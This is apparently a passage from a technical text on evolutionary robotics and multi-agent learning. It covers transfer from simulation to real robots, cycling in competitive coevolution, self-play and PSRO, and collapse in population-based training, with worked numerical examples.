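In simulation, all nine methods clearly outperformed a random walk, in which robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle and then turn by a random amount. On the physical robots, they were only marginally better than the random walk. The small differences between the methods in simulation also disappeared, so the simulated results would not have helped anyone choose between them.

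The random walk performed about equally well in simulation and reality. Nobody had optimised it in the simulator, so it could not have come to depend on the simulator's errors. Its stable score suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate for ordinary driving and that much of the drop came from selection. The simulator may still have been inaccurate for the evolved behaviours, which brought robots close together more often.

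A tenth design method, Chocolate, lost much less performance and did significantly better on the physical robots than all the neuro-evolutionary ones. It combines six ready-made behaviours, such as driving towards a light, with six conditions for switching between them, instead of evolving neural networks. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute its success to the smaller range of behaviours it can produce, which leaves less room for overfitting the simulator. That is plausible, though one of them, Mauro Birattari, helped develop Chocolate. Its modules also contain human knowledge about what works on these robots, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

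All the methods used the standard precautions of adding noise to the simulation models and randomising starting positions, but they still failed. This need not contradict Jakobi, because noise of this kind may not cover two of the likely causes. Simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while real ones got stuck. The simulator also treated all 20 robots as identical, but slight differences between the real robots' sensors and motors broke up the orderly circular paths that some of the controllers relied on. In Jakobi's terms, the simulator's wall friction and identical robots were regularities that a controller could use. Varying them between trials might have helped, but Hasselmann and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that corrections based on failures in particular missions may not carry over to others.

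### Domain randomisation and the price of too much noise

Domain randomisation is reinforcement learning's version of Jakobi's variation between trials. At the start of each episode, the training program draws new values for physical properties such as mass, friction, motor strength and the delay between a command and the movement. Engineers hope that the policy will then handle the real robot as if it were one more draw. They usually apply this method to a full physics engine, varying the numbers in its equations but not the equations themselves, so it does not protect against errors in the equations. For example, varying friction in a simulator that lacks air resistance does not add air resistance. Jakobi's method would treat such gaps as implementation aspects and fill them with random values.

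A policy with memory can also use the first moments of an episode to work out which simulator settings were drawn, for instance from how far the robot slides when it brakes. It can then adjust to those settings, whereas a policy without memory has to use one compromise for all of them.

With either kind of policy, the designer must choose how widely to vary each property. Suppose three controllers differ in how much error in the simulated friction they tolerate. Controller A scores 10 if friction is within 5% of its nominal value, B scores 7 if it is within 20%, and C scores 4 if it is within 60%. Outside these limits, A and B score 2. If friction varies evenly over the chosen range, their average scores in training are:

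| Range of friction in training | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5% | 10.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | A |
| ±20% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | B |
| ±60% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 | C |

If the real friction is 15% above nominal, A scores 2, B 7 and C 4. Too narrow a range therefore lowers the score by 5 points, and too wide a range lowers it by 3. The range does not need to be exact, because B comes first for any range between about ±8% and ±50%.

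Excess variation can lower scores by far more than three points. Jakobi warns that any evolutionary algorithm can cope with only so much randomness, and beyond this limit, controllers that score reliably do not evolve at all. A rough simulation needs more variation to cover its errors, so it reaches the limit sooner. An accurate model of the base set is therefore still worth having, even though Jakobi's method does not strictly require one.

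### Finishing on the physical robot

Evolution on physical robots avoids simulator errors, though Thompson's circuit shows that it can still produce results that depend on local conditions. It is also slow, wears out the hardware, and requires a way to recharge the robot and return it to a starting position. *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots* (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2017) examines how much a physical robot can learn in one hour, enough time for 120 evaluations, and whether starting in simulation helps.

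In their simplest task, the robot had to drive fast and straight while avoiding obstacles. The fitness formula was nearly the same as in the Khepera corridor. Some runs began with random networks. Others began with the best network from a simulation that modelled the sensors in one of three ways: with readings recorded from the real sensors, with perfect readings, or with added random noise of about 5% of the sensor's maximum. They made five runs of each kind and counted the evaluations in which the robot performed well.

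| Starting point | Successful evaluations |
|---|---|
| Simulation with recorded sensor readings | 85.8% |
| Random networks | 38.0% |
| Simulation with perfect sensors | 9.5% |
| Simulation with added noise | 6.5% |

Starting from either of the cruder simulations gave worse results than using no simulation, probably because it kept the search close to behaviours that did not work on the robot. Adding noise did not help, and the noise was a guess applied throughout every trial, which is the kind Jakobi warns about. However, all five runs from each simulation began with the same network, so the table may partly reflect chance differences in quality between those three networks. The starting point made no significant difference in two harder tasks, finding a small target and gathering three robots in one area, where success rates were between 3.7% and 14.8%.

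Evolution on physical robots can also deal with changes that no simulator included. After three robots had spent an hour learning to gather, Silva and colleagues limited one wheel on some of them to between 50% and 75% of its top speed and let evolution continue for another hour. When all three robots had a faulty wheel, 14.7% of evaluations succeeded, compared with 11.5% before the faults. When only one robot was faulty, 3.0% succeeded. The robots exchanged controllers over a wireless network, and controllers from the two healthy robots made the faulty one drive in circles.

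Even with random starting networks on the easiest task, most evaluations failed. A small wheeled robot in a wooden arena survives these failures, but a heavy or expensive one may not. For such robots, physical trials are better used to check and correct simulated evolution than to replace it.

### A procedure for simulated selection

The following procedure combines these methods. Its recommendations on timing and number of trials are rules of thumb, and no experiment described here has tested the whole sequence.

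1. Write down what the behaviour needs from the world, and model that. List everything else that the simulation contains, including defaults that nobody chose deliberately, such as identical robots or perfectly smooth walls.
2. Measure the modelled properties on several robots and on different days. Vary each one between trials over at least the measured spread, with some allowance for conditions that the measurements missed. Use recorded sensor readings where possible.
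3. Vary the items on the second list much more widely, so that no controller can profit from them. Include the noise level itself among the things that change between trials.
4. Start with narrow ranges if nothing evolves, and widen them as the agents improve. If scores collapse whenever a certain range widens, model that property more accurately instead of adding more noise.
5. Run a simple controller that nobody has optimised in both the simulator and the world. If its scores differ substantially, correct the simulator before selecting anything in it.
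6. Test the current best controllers on the physical robot early in the run, and again each time the number of generations doubles. Save a copy of the population at each test.

The tests in the last step are cheap compared with the simulated part of the run. Ten physical trials of two minutes at each of four checkpoints take 80 minutes, while 200,000 simulation runs of the same length correspond to about nine months of robot time. They might produce these (invented) results:

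| Generation | Simulated score | Physical score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| 400 | 7.9 | 4.2 |

The gap more than doubles between generations 100 and 200, but the physical score barely changes, so the extra generations waste computing time but do no measurable harm. Further selection is hurting transfer when the simulated score keeps rising and the physical score falls by more than chance can explain. If single physical trials have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages of ten trials has a standard error of 0.45, and a drop of less than about 0.9 could easily be luck. The drop of 1.4 between generations 100 and 400 is larger than that. The engineer should go back to the population saved at generation 100 and test it on fresh trials, because the highest of four checkpoint scores tends to be slightly inflated by luck.

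Going back to generation 100 recovers the lost performance but leaves the flaw in the simulator. Comparing how the generation 400 controller behaves on the robot and in the simulator may show which regularity it relies on. If the engineer can vary that regularity between trials, evolution can continue from generation 100, and further gains are more likely to carry over to the robot. If not, the engineer can use the physical results collected so far as the first data for the transferability approach.

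## Selecting agents against each other

A simulator's flaws stay the same from one generation to the next, which gives agents time to exploit them. An opponent under selection keeps changing, and it gets harder to beat without the designer writing harder tests. In competitive coevolution, two populations evolve together, and each agent's fitness depends on contests against members of the other population. In self-play, a learner trains against itself or its own earlier versions. Designers who use either method hope for an arms race, in which each side's improvements force the other to improve. But the two sides may instead cycle, repeatedly returning to old strategies. Floreano and Keller describe predator and prey robots that did this.

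### A chase over 100 generations

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano investigated when an arms race happens. They used two Khepera robots in a white-walled arena 47 cm square. The predator had a camera that located the prey within a 36-degree field of view. The prey had no camera, but its top speed of 160 mm per second was twice the predator's. Both had infrared sensors with a range of 3 to 4 cm. The reported data come from a simulator. The basic experiment gave similar results on physical robots, though the extra noise eliminated some brittle strategies.

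Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations. Every robot competed once against the best opponent from each of the ten previous generations. In the first few generations, the experimenters made up the ten contests with opponents chosen at random from those available. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 50 seconds and 0 if it did not, and the prey scored the reverse. The 20 highest scorers in each population then each left five mutated copies. Nolfi and Floreano repeated the run ten times from different random populations. One run required 200,000 chases, or up to 116 days of robot time.

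In every run, the two populations went round the same four steps:

1. Predators chase prey that wait beside a wall. The prey's sensors do not cover every direction, so it often detects the predator too late.
2. Prey switch to driving fast all the time, and the slower predators can no longer catch them.
3. Predators stop chasing. They stay in roughly the same area and attack only when a prey comes into a favourable position.
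4. Prey go back to waiting, which is safe from a predator that does not approach. Predators then return to chasing.

In the best run, the prey began driving fast in generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and took it up again in generations 58 and 98. The actual changes were less clear-cut than this, because each strategy only made a win more likely and a population could contain several strategies at once. The prey usually switched first. With their limited sensors, they could improve a given way of escaping only so far, and after that switching to a different strategy helped them more than refining the old one.

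### Why current fitness cannot show progress

A score from contests depends on the opponent as much as on the agent. If every predator met every prey, the average scores of the two populations would always add up to 1, so they could never both rise, however skilful both became. If the predators' average stays at 0.5, both populations may have stayed the same or improved equally. If it rises, the predators may have improved or the prey may have got worse. This is called the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

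Nolfi and Floreano measured progress with a Master Tournament, which gives every generation the same opponents. After the run, the best predator of each generation competes once against the best prey of every generation. With 100 generations, this takes 10,000 contests, and each champion gets a score out of 100.

Averaged over the ten runs, these scores did not rise. In the best run, both sides improved for a while and then suddenly got worse. Later champions did not reliably beat opponents from much earlier generations. The populations had evolved effective strategies but kept replacing them with others that worked better against recent opponents and worse against the rest.

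### The hall of fame

As a remedy, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew had proposed saving the best agent of every generation in a "hall of fame" and continuing to use it as an opponent. Nolfi and Floreano tried a version in which each robot still had ten contests, but against opponents drawn at random from all earlier generations. Master Tournament scores now rose throughout the run and ended near the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before, but refined them instead of dropping them. In direct contests between the best robots from each method, those evolved with the hall of fame tended to do better, though by less than expected from their tournament scores.

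The result changed when the prey had a camera with a 240-degree view. The prey could now keep getting better at escaping, and standard coevolution produced an arms race without any archive. The hall of fame raised tournament scores further, but in direct contests, the robots from standard coevolution tended to beat those from the hall of fame. Results varied a lot between runs in both experiments, so each outcome is only a tendency.

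One likely reason is that recent opponents become rare as the archive grows. In generation 20, about five of the ten opponents come from the latest ten generations. In generation 100, only about one does, so selection mostly rewards beating strategies that the other population no longer uses. The experiment also exposes a weakness of the Master Tournament. Its opponents all come from the robot's own run, so a robot can do very well in it and still lose to robots from another run.

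Nolfi and Floreano question whether cycling is always a failure. In three of their four set-ups, they could quickly evolve an opponent from scratch that beat a coevolved champion held fixed. If every strategy has a simple counter, no strategy can beat all the others, and switching to whatever works now may be the best a population can do. Cycling is still a problem for a designer who needs one controller to face unknown opponents.

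The fourth set-up showed an advantage of coevolution. The robots carried lamps and light sensors in an arena with 13 obstacles, and the prey learned to let a predator come within about 100 mm before fleeing. When predators evolved against a fixed champion prey, eight runs out of ten failed, and the best predators in those runs caught it less than 15% of the time. Coevolved predators caught the champion prey of their own run at least 25% of the time in nine runs out of ten. In coevolution the first prey are unskilled too, which avoids a start in which nearly every predator scores zero.

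### Three number games

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, reduced coevolution to games between numbers. Larger numbers are better by definition, so an observer can compare contest results with real quality. Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describe Watson and Pollack's settings and results.

In the first game, each agent is a single number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. Two populations of 25 both reached the maximum when every agent faced 15 opponents. When every agent faced only one, the populations repeatedly disengaged, meaning that one got so far ahead that contests no longer separated good agents from bad ones on either side. If one population's numbers lie between 60 and 70 and the other's between 40 and 50, for example, agents at 41 and 49 both score zero. More opponents help prevent this while the populations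 still overlap. An agent that can beat a tenth of its opponents has a 79% chance of at least one win in 15 contests, but only a 10% chance in one.

Disengagement can also undo earlier progress, since most random changes make a nearly optimal agent worse. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, warn that populations of such agents are likely to degenerate while selection is absent. Their remedy, reduced virulence, changes how the stronger side is scored so that an agent no longer scores highest by being as hard to beat as possible. Noble compares this to teaching, where a useful test separates the students instead of failing them all.

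The second game produces over-specialisation. Each agent is a list of ten numbers, and two agents are compared on the number where they differ most, with the higher number winning. With lists of three, (9, 1, 1) beats (5, 4, 4) because the largest difference is in the first number, even though the loser has the higher total. The populations improved only a few numbers at a time, and no generalists evolved.

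In the third game, the number on which two agents are most alike decides. This makes the game intransitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A:

| Agent | Numbers | Total | Beats | Because |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | B | first numbers are closer, 1 > 0 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3 | C | second numbers are closer, 3 > 2 |
| C | (3, 2) | 5 | A | second numbers are closer, 2 > 1 |

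C agents are the best of the three, but B agents would replace a population of them, and A agents would then replace the B agents, with every newcomer winning its contests. Noble reports that selection in this game could lower real quality.

The example is adapted from Funes and Pujals's *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, which also proves that an intransitive game need not prevent progress. Its simplest algorithm keeps one agent and replaces it with any mutant that beats it. In the two-number version of this game, without an upper limit, the agent improves at a constant average speed. Half of the winning mutants are better on both numbers. The rest lose more on one number than they gain on the other, but the improvements outweigh these losses on average. In a perfectly balanced game, where the winning mutations cancel out, the agent wanders at random, and larger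 populations do not help. Progress therefore depends on the average effect of winning mutations, which the existence of a cycle does not determine.

### Filtering out opportunistic gains

Two decades after the first predator and prey experiments, Simione and Nolfi (2019) reported progress that lasted tens of thousands of generations in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. They attribute cycling to opportunistic changes, which improve results against current opponents but worsen them against others. Their algorithm discards these changes by testing each improvement against opponents that were not used to produce it, much as engineers use a validation set to detect overfitting.

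Both populations contain 80 simulated robots. One phase works as follows:

1. Sort the 80 opponents into ten groups according to which agents do well against them, and take the best from each group.
2. For each of these ten opponents, choose the agent that does best against it.
3. Evolve the chosen agents for 100 generations against the ten opponents. A mutated copy replaces its parent if it scores at least as well.
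4. Test the ten evolved agents and the 80 original ones against all 80 opponents, with more credit for beating strong ones.
5. Keep the best 80 of the 90 agents.

Suppose an agent wins half its contests against each of 80 opponents. After 100 generations, its descendant wins 80% against the ten training opponents but 40% against the other 70. The descendant's average over all 80 is (10 × 80% + 70 × 40%) / 80 = 45%, so it ranks below its ancestor, at least before the extra credit for strong opponents. Selection on the training opponents alone would have kept the descendant.

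Simione and Nolfi ran this five times for 150,000 generations, with the two populations taking turns to evolve. Predators from generation 130,000 did significantly better against prey from generation 70,000 than against the prey of their own time. Predators kept improving against the final prey until about generation 80,000, and prey improved against the final predators until about generation 120,000. A control algorithm without the filter showed no long-term progress of either kind. A simpler version that kept the filter but chose opponents only by their average score also made progress, though its robots did worse in direct contests. This suggests that the filter produced most of the effect and the variety of opponents some of it.

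The evidence comes from one task and five runs per method. The filter also can't detect when an agent loses the ability to beat a strategy that has died out in the opposing population. Simione and Nolfi cite the 1998 work as evidence that a hall of fame gives worse robots than standard coevolution, but that result held only when the prey had cameras. Cycling remains a problem in more recent work. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) propose keeping certain "marker" individuals across generations so that agents always face some of the same opponents.

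### Why beating the last version is not enough

A reinforcement learner in self-play faces the same difficulty. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain when self-play works by splitting any such game into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, every agent has a rating, and the difference between two ratings determines the result. A version that beats its predecessor then beats all earlier versions too. The Elo system used in chess makes a closely related assumption, with the chance of winning depending only on the difference:

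chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × rating difference))

Here α is a positive constant. Under this formula, a learner needs opponents near its own level. A small improvement raises the chance of winning in proportion to P × (1 − P), where P is the current chance. This product is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so a much weaker opponent provides about one twenty-fifth of the signal that an equal one does. This loss of signal is the reinforcement learning counterpart of disengagement. Self-play avoids it because the opponent improves along with the learner.

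The disc game has no transitive part. Each agent is a point v = (v₁, v₂) inside a circle, and its result against another agent w is

result = v₁ × w₂ − v₂ × w₁

A positive result is a win and a negative one a loss. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, and self-play starts at (1, 0) and always finds the best possible reply to the latest agent:

| Agent | Position | Result against previous agent | Result against agent 1 |
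|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | – | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |

Each agent after the first beats its predecessor by the largest possible margin, yet agent 4 loses to agent 1, and agent 5 is identical to agent 1. A developer who compared each version only with the one before would see four improvements in a row. The agent at the centre, (0, 0), draws against every opponent, so it never loses but can't beat even a weak one.

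### Training against a population

If no single agent is best, a learner can train against a mixture of agents instead. Marc Lanctot and others introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a family of methods that build the mixture step by step. In the version that Balduzzi and colleagues call the response to the Nash, the algorithm:

1. plays all the agents in the population against each other and records the results in a table;
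2. calculates a Nash equilibrium of the table, which is a set of proportions in which to mix the agents so that no agent in the population can beat the mixture on average;
3. trains a new agent against opponents drawn in those proportions, using reinforcement learning or any other method that finds a good reply;
4. adds the new agent to the population and starts again.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that contains only rock first adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium is all paper, and the next agent is scissors. Self-play would now return to rock, but PSRO still has all three agents, and its equilibrium becomes one third of each, which nothing can beat on average. Duplicates don't change this mix. If the population held rock, paper and nine copies of scissors, the nine copies would share one third of the probability, whereas choosing opponents at random would mostly train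 the learner to play rock.

Reaching equilibrium can also stop learning too early. In the disc game, if a population contains a rock-paper-scissors relationship, some mixture of its agents already behaves like the agent at the centre, and no agent can beat that mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore propose a variant in which each agent in the equilibrium trains only against the agents that it beats or draws with. The variant ignores each agent's weaknesses because training rock to beat paper would make it more like scissors, and the population would lose variety. However, it risks producing a growing collection of specialists that each exploit one particular opponent.

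They tested these methods on Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide ten coins between three areas and win an area by placing more coins on it. With equal amounts of training, their variant did best and self-play did worst. However, self-play was at a disadvantage because only its final agent was evaluated, while the other methods were evaluated on whole populations. When all the agents from self-play were included, it slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO in this game, though it still came last in a second game. Simply keeping old versions may therefore provide part of the benefit. The comparison also left out the games needed to fill the results table, whose number grows with the square of the population. With 100 agents and 100 games per pair, this comes to 495,000 games.

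AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, used a related method called league training. Its league kept agents from earlier in training as opponents and added exploiters, agents that train to find weaknesses in the main ones. An exploiter's strategy might fail against everybody else, but if it beats the main agents, they have to learn an answer to it. (Testers use the same idea when they train opponents against an agent that has finished learning.)

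### How many agents a population needs

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that games people enjoy share a structure that limits the problem. The strongest players have only a few effective styles, and the weakest have only a few ways to lose to everybody. Players of middling skill have a wide range of strategies, many of which beat one another in cycles. A plot of such a game, with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, is shaped like a spinning top.

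The middle can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Their proof uses strategies that identify themselves by their opening moves, then win or lose on purpose depending on the opponent. No sensible player would do this, but a learning algorithm that only has to beat a given set of opponents might find equally odd strategies.

A simplified game shows why population size matters. Suppose each level of skill has its own rock, paper and scissors, and every agent beats all agents from lower levels. A learner that always looks for the weakest agent able to beat its latest one goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, all on the same level. If it must instead beat a population containing all three on average, no agent on that level can do so, and the next agent must come from a higher level.

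Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on real games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. For most of the games, they collected about 1,000 ready-made agents of varying strength and recorded the result of every pairing. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, and somewhat larger ones improved before getting stuck in a cycle at a higher level. Above a critical size, which differed between games, the population reached the best strategies in almost all experiments. In the disc game, populations of every size cycled, while in a purely transitive game a single agent was enough to reach the best strategy.

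The experiment selected from existing agents instead of training new ones, so the critical sizes do not carry over to a real training run. A developer also has no practical way to calculate the critical size in advance for a large game. But the result suggests that a population can be smaller if it starts from stronger agents, such as ones that have first learned to imitate skilled people, because these agents begin above the widest part of the top.

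### Self-play on the road

Self-play has also worked outside purely competitive games. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes a driving policy trained entirely in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself, with no human driving data. The policy then performed well in tests among recorded human drivers. Developers have since applied self-play to tasks that language models write for themselves.

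Strategies probably cycle less in driving than in pursuit because one driver's gain is usually not another's loss. When two cars meet at a junction, both drivers do better if they avoid a crash. Much of the task also stays the same whatever the other drivers do. Staying in lane helps in any traffic, so a new strategy that lost this skill would not spread.

Nolfi and Floreano made the same argument about their robots and tested it in five arenas with different sizes and obstacles. Master Tournament scores rose in some runs, but the average over all ten rose only slightly, and only for the first 20 generations. A rich environment alone was not enough in their experiment, which suggests that shared interests are the more important difference. Drivers still compete in some situations. Pushing into a gap works while others give way and stops working once they don't, so the mix of cautious and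 aggressive driving could still cycle.

Shared interests bring a different danger, because copies of one policy could develop a habit that other drivers do not share, such as always giving way to the car on the left. The copies would never crash into each other, and more self-play would only strengthen the habit. Tests among human drivers are therefore more informative than any number of simulated kilometres among copies.

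### Choosing an opponent pool

A designer can first measure how cyclic the game is by taking ten agents from different stages of a trial run and playing each pair often enough to know which usually wins. Ten agents make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The designer then counts the groups that form a circle, in which each agent beats the next. A transitive game has no such groups, and a game decided by coin flips would have about 30.

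When there are few circles, self-play against the latest version takes little compute and is probably sufficient, with occasional games against older versions as a check. When there are many, the pool should contain recent opponents to maintain pressure to improve and old ones to penalise the loss of earlier skills. Drawing half of the opponents from each group is a reasonable starting point that keeps the archive from crowding out recent opponents, which happened in generation 100 of the hall-of-fame experiment.

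The pool should also contain opponents that differ in who can beat them, since two agents may look different but have the same weakness. Opponents that the learner nearly always beats or never beats add little. They can stay in the archive for occasional checks but should take up few training games. The designer should also keep some opponents, preferably from a separate run, out of training and accept a new agent only if it does no worse against them than the previous one.

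### Reading a table of generations

To find out whether a run is making progress, the designer can save the best agents at regular intervals and play every saved generation against every other. Suppose a predator and prey experiment gives these (invented) percentages of contests won by the predator:

| | Prey 20 | Prey 40 | Prey 60 | Prey 80 | Prey 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predator 20** | 50 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
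| **Predator 40** | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| **Predator 60** | 50 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| **Predator 80** | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| **Predator 100** | 50 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the contests between contemporaries. Predators win 50% of these throughout, as they could in either an arms race or a standstill. The other results show that the run has gone in a circle. Generation 100 has exactly the same results as generation 20, and the predators from generation 80 win only 20% of the time against the prey from generation 20. The results just below the diagonal would suggest steady improvement if read alone, because each predator beats the previous prey 80% of the time.

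In an arms race, later predators would do better against the same prey, so percentages would rise down each column. They would also fall from left to right along each row. The lower left half of the table shows how predators do against earlier prey, and the upper right half shows the harder test, against prey that had not yet evolved. With 100 contests per cell, a result near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so small differences between cells could be due to chance.

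Real tables are rarely this regular. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) examined 22 published plots that compare agents with their opponents' ancestors. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular patchwork of blocks and stripes, like a tartan. None had the regular diagonal bands that a steady cycle produces. Irregular cycles can produce tartan patterns, but Cartlidge and Bullock show that random drift can too. They name the 1998 robot study among those that had taken such patterns as evidence of cycling. Nolfi and Floreano also had separate evidence, because they had watched the robots' behaviour and recorded when each strategy came back. A designer whose table shows a tartan pattern should also watch the agents and record when strategies return.

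The interval between saved generations also matters. Cartlidge and Bullock coevolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players, which completed a cycle about every 40 generations. A table that included only every 40th generation would have recorded the players at the same point in every cycle and shown no change. Stronger selection or more mutation generally shortened the cycles, so a designer who increases either should also save agents more often.

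## Running population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) periodically replaces the worst networks in a population with copies of the best, so the networks compete for computing time. They usually never meet, unlike coevolving agents, which test each other. PBT slightly changes each copy's hyperparameters, so it can tune the learning rate (how far one gradient update moves the weights) during training. However, it selects learning rates by the scores networks reach before the next comparison, and in long runs this has produced worse agents than training the same number of networks without selection.

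### One round of PBT

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* gives this procedure for reinforcement learners:

1. Start between 10 and 80 networks with random weights, and draw each network's hyperparameters at random from chosen ranges.
2. Train every network separately with gradient updates.
3. Score each network by its average reward over the last ten episodes.
4. Once a network has trained for 1 to 10 million steps since its last comparison, rank it against the others. If it is in the bottom 20%, overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random network from the top 20%.
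5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, or sometimes draw a new value from the original range.
6. Continue until the training budget runs out, and keep the network with the highest score.

Suppose a network in the bottom fifth has a learning rate of 0.0010 and copies one with a rate of 0.0004. It takes the better network's weights and continues with a rate of 0.00032 or 0.00048, while the better network carries on unchanged. A network is replaced only if it falls into the bottom fifth, so a good one can't be lost through an unlucky draw, as it can under roulette-wheel selection.

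The procedure also has a more cautious copying rule, in which each network picks another at random and copies it only if the other's last ten episodes were better by a statistically significant margin. With noise of 3 per episode, as in the earlier examples, the gap between their averages must exceed about 2.8 at the usual 5% level, whereas truncation copies however small the gap is.

The natural comparison is random search, which trains the same number of networks for the same number of steps, leaves their random hyperparameters fixed and keeps the best network. These are the average scores of the best networks, as percentages of human performance:

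| Tasks | Networks | Random search | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 DeepMind Lab levels (3D mazes and similar tasks) | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| 4 Atari games | 80 | 147% | 181% |
| 6 StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | 36% | 39% |

PBT also improved a translation network whose learning-rate schedule people had already tuned with great effort. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 22.30 to 22.65.

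Population-based training worked best when networks copied both weights and hyperparameters. On four DeepMind Lab levels with 20 networks, the average score was 68 when networks copied both, 55 when they copied only weights, and 43 when they copied only hyperparameters, compared with 58 for random search. A learning rate that suits a well-trained network may not suit a poorly trained one, which could explain why copying only hyperparameters gave the lowest score.

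Part of the gain comes from a network discovering a useful tactic by luck, because its copies inherit the tactic along with the weights. Copying a network that only scored well by luck brings no such gain, because the high score disappears on the next measurement.

PBT gave more variable and sometimes poorer results with populations of 10 or fewer. With 10 networks, it scored below random search on two of the four Atari games. With 20 it beat random search on all four, and with 80 it scored 9,001 on Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 6,506 for random search. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* recommends 20 to 40 networks, with diminishing returns beyond that. It attributes the weaker results of small populations to PBT being a greedy algorithm, which takes whatever looks best now and can get stuck if the population holds too few alternatives.

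### Why learning rates fall too soon

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, attribute this greediness to how often selection happens, and describe two ways frequent selection can make a population collapse. One is hyperparameter collapse, which affects settings whose reduction improves the score at first but harms it later. The learning rate is the clearest example. Gradient updates are noisy, so a high learning rate keeps pushing the weights away from good values. Lowering the rate raises the score almost immediately, but also slows the network's movement towards better weights.

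Suppose two copies of a network train with different learning rates. The high-rate copy improves by 1 point per million steps but loses a fixed 5 points to noise. The low-rate copy improves by 0.4 points per million steps and loses a fixed 1 point. After one million steps, the low-rate copy leads by 3.4 points. The high-rate copy overtakes it after about 6.7 million steps and leads by 26 points after 50 million. An algorithm that selects every million steps would discard the high-rate copy before it could overtake.

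Selection favours another cut in the next round for the same reason. Ten such cuts, each multiplying the learning rate by 0.8, leave about 11% of the original rate. If selection happens every million steps, this can take as little as 10 million steps. The rate can drop faster when the population starts with a wide range of values, because copies of one low-rate network can replace all the others without any cuts.

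The original perturbation rule slightly biases the rate downward. One cut and one rise multiply the rate by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so 50 of each leave 13% of it, even if selection favours neither higher nor lower rates. Doulazmi and colleagues used factors of 0.8 and 1.25, which cancel exactly, so this bias can't explain the declines in their runs.

They also let PBT adjust PPO's entropy cost, which controls how strongly training rewards a policy for varying its choices. Lowering it lets the policy concentrate on the best actions it has found but makes it less likely to discover others.

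### How one lineage takes over

Diversity collapse comes from the copying itself. Suppose a population has 32 networks, and in every round random members of the top quarter replace the bottom quarter. If one network and its descendants always rank first, a single descendant makes up one of the eight winners and receives one of the eight free places on average. The lineage doubles each round until it holds all eight winning places, and then gains eight places per round:

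| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in the lineage | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |

If selection happens every million steps, the whole population descends from one network after about six million steps. The copies diverge as they learn from different random episodes, but they all start from the same solution and may never learn a different one.

A population can end with a single surviving lineage without having collapsed. In the Atari runs of *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, all the final networks descended from one initial network, but several other lineages had survived for a long time, and PBT still did much better than random search. Since no new networks enter the population, the number of original lineages can never rise. If luck alone decided every ranking among 32 networks, one lineage would take over after about 80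 rounds on average. A takeover within six to ten rounds is more worrying than one that takes 80, because it happens before most of the alternatives have had time to develop.

### Fifty million steps and a billion

Doulazmi and colleagues tested how much these collapses reduced performance on five simulated robots from Brax, a physics simulator that runs on graphics processors. They trained 32 networks with PPO, tuned the learning rate and the entropy cost, and selected every million steps. Each score was an average over 512 episodes, so chance had little effect on the scores. They repeated every experiment with seven random seeds and averaged the middle half of the results.

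| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

Brax's default length for most of these tasks is 50 million steps. A designer who stopped there would have chosen PBT for Walker2D, where it led by 16%. Over the next 950 million steps on that task, PBT gained 48 points while random search gained 3,696. By then, a single network with default hyperparameters scored 4,261, more than the best of PBT's 32 networks. PBT still led only on Hopper, where its lead had shrunk to less than 1%.

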